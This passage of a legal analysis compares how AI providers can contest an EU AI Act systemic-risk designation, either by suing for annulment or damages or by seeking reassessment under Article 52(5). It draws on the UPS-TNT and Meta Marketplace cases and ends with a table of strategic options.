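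The UPS case shows how large the gap can be. In January 2013, the Commission prohibited UPS from taking over the delivery company TNT. The General Court annulled the prohibition in 2017 because the Commission had not shown UPS the final version of its econometric model. By then, FedEx had bought TNT. UPS claimed EUR 1.742 billion in damages, mostly for savings it had expected from the merger.

The judges accepted that withholding the model was a sufficiently serious breach, but UPS received nothing because it had not shown that seeing the model would have changed the outcome. UPS had also announced its withdrawal from the merger as soon as it learned of the prohibition, and this broke the causal link. UPS argued that the law forbade it to go ahead, but the Court of Justice treated the withdrawal as a finding of fact that it could not reopen. UPS had also paid TNT a termination fee of EUR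 200 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Termination of the UPS-TNT merger agreement* (2023) explains that this loss came from a contract UPS had freely signed.

In September, the latest claim of this kind, by an Italian bank for EUR 203.3 million, also failed, although the judges had found a sufficiently serious breach of state aid rules (MLex, *BdM Banca shouldn’t get compensation over defeated state aid case*, 2026).

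An AI provider that cancels an EU launch after a designation would face the same objection as UPS, because Article 55 does not prohibit the launch. A refund it had promised a customer in the event of designation would resemble the termination fee. The provider would have a better claim for the extra cost of evaluations and security, but it could not include work it would have done anyway, and leading developers already test their models extensively.

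Liability for damages also depends on the kind of error. EU courts have long held that inadequate reasons do not by themselves make the EU liable, and they are reluctant to treat a mistake in a difficult technical assessment as sufficiently serious. Wolters Kluwer's *The Chicken or Egg Dilemma* suggests that Meta might now claim damages over Marketplace. Meta would do better to base such a claim on the Commission's use of the wrong period than on its poor explanation.

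A claimant must normally file for damages within five years of the harmful event. UPS filed its claim a month before the fifth anniversary of the prohibition, while the Commission's appeal against the annulment was still pending. An AI provider may also have to file before it knows the final result of its first case.

### Reassessment under Article 52(5)

A provider can request reassessment because of what has changed since the designation, whereas a lawsuit concerns errors in the original decision. The provider can first ask six months after the designation, and its reasons must be "objective, detailed and new", where "new" means that they arose after the decision. The Commission must take the request into account and "may" decide to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

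The most obvious new reason is that other models have improved. At the rate METR measured, an unchanged model that matched the best public models at designation would have about a third of the time horizon of the best public models six months later. The provider has a good argument that this relative decline counts, because high-impact capabilities are relative to the frontier, though the Commission could object that a model able to help a hacker in January can still do so in July. Retraining that removes a dangerous ability, or a large fall in the number of business users, could also qualify.

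A mistake in the Commission's original decision would not qualify as a ground for reassessment, even if the provider discovered it only later. Article 4 of the DMA, by contrast, also lets the Commission reconsider a gatekeeper designation that relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The AI Act also lacks both the DMA's review every three years and the DSA's guaranteed release after a year below the user threshold.

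#### Models classified by compute

Article 52(5), as reproduced by the European Commission, covers only models designated "pursuant to paragraph 4", which is the Annex XIII path. It does not mention models with automatic status, or models designated under Article 52(1) because their providers did not notify the Commission.

Article 52(5) oddly allows the provider of a strong model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations to request reassessment after six months, but not the provider of a weaker model trained with 1.1 × 10^25. The second provider could ask the Commission to apply Article 52(5) by analogy, on grounds of equal treatment. The Commission would point to the words "paragraph 4" and to the provider's chance to file a rebuttal.

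If the Commission rejected a rebuttal, the provider can ask it to reconsider that decision because of substantial new facts. This is a weaker right than Article 52(5) gives, but the provider might at least be able to challenge a refusal. A provider that never filed a rebuttal has no decision for the Commission to reconsider. It could argue that its model lost the status automatically when it fell behind the most advanced models, because Article 51(1) applies to a model that "meets" the condition. But if it stopped complying on that basis, it would risk a fine. A higher threshold, if the Commission adopts one, would be a much safer basis for stopping.

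### Marketplace as a comparison

Meta tried both routes for Marketplace. It sued on 15 November 2023 (PPC Land, *EU court kills Meta's Marketplace gatekeeper status but keeps Messenger*, 2026), and on 5 March 2024, two days before its DMA obligations began, it asked the Commission to drop the designation. Between those dates, it tightened enforcement against businesses that used Marketplace in breach of its rules. Hirst (2025), in *Meta purged up to 200,000 Marketplace businesses to shed DMA yoke*, reported that Meta removed more than 150,000 sellers in the EU shortly before making the request.

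The Commission asked Meta for further information three times. It then found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024, and repealed the designation on 23 April 2025. According to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), this was the first time it had removed a service from a gatekeeper's designation.

Meta's request for reassessment took less than 14 months, while its lawsuit took almost 31. But the request succeeded only because Meta had changed the service, and the Commission did not have to admit any error in its first decision. The court annulled the designation 13 months after the Commission had repealed it. A Commission spokesperson called the annulment's impact "limited" in Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026). Meta, quoted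 in Republic World's *Meta Loses Challenge Against EU Gatekeeper Label for Messenger*, said the judgment confirmed that Marketplace "should not have been designated in the first place", a stronger conclusion than the court reached.

Suppose the Commission designates an AI model under Annex XIII and notifies the provider on 15 January 2027. The provider must sue by 25 March, but it cannot request reassessment until 15 July. If the Commission took as long as it did over Marketplace, it would answer in early September 2028. A 26-month court case would end in May 2029. Reassessment would probably finish sooner despite starting later, but a provider that waited for the answer before deciding whether to sue would have lost the right.

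### When the designation or the model is gone

After the repeal, the General Court had to decide whether Meta still had a legal interest in the case. The Commission didn't dispute that it did, but the judges must check this themselves. They held that a repeal ends a decision only for the future and is not an admission that it was unlawful, whereas an annulment removes the decision from the start. Meta had to apply the DMA to Marketplace from 7 March 2024 until the repeal, and only an annulment could remove the legal basis for that obligation.

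An applicant can also retain an interest in preventing a repeat of the error or in claiming damages, even if the judgment cannot undo everything. Wolters Kluwer notes, for example, that Meta had already made Marketplace accessible without going through Facebook and built new data tools for its users.

An AI provider that withdraws its model during the case can rely on the same reasoning. If it received the designation in January 2027 and withdrew the model that October, it would still have been subject to Article 55 for nine months. It might have paid for evaluations, or it might face a fine for that period. It should tell the court about these consequences, with dates and amounts, as soon as it withdraws the model.

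If the provider replaces the model and the Commission counts the replacement as a version of the same model, the designation still applies and the provider clearly has an interest in challenging it. If the replacement is a new model, the provider can base that interest on the duties the designation imposed in the past and on the risk that the Commission will repeat its legal error. That risk is easier to show for a disputed reading of Annex XIII than for a mistake in one test of the old model.

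The provider's interest in an annulment would be most doubtful if the Commission withdrew the designation retroactively, because that would give the provider most of what an annulment could. The provider would then need a specific remaining reason, such as a damages claim. The General Court stressed that the Commission had repealed the Marketplace designation "rather than withdrawn" it.

### Choosing between them

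The table applies to models designated under Annex XIII. Article 52(5) does not apply to a model classified by compute, so its provider can normally only comply or challenge the rejection of a rebuttal.

| Course | Conditions that favour it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sue | The decision contains a clear legal error, a serious gap in its reasons or a breach of hearing rights; the point will matter for later models; or a fine for past conduct is likely | The duties normally continue during the case, and the Commission may designate the model again |
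| Seek reassessment | The original decision was sound, but the model has since changed or fallen well behind the frontier | The Commission may decline to reassess, and success does not remove past duties |
| Do both | The decision was flawed when the Commission adopted it, and new facts also favour the provider | The provider pays for two procedures and must keep its arguments consistent, for example by stating that changes to the model do not concede the original finding |
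| Comply | The model is clearly at the frontier, the provider already does most of what Article 55 requires, or it will soon replace the model with one that clearly has the status | Once the time limit for suing has passed, the provider probably cannot contest the designation when the Commission enforces the duties |
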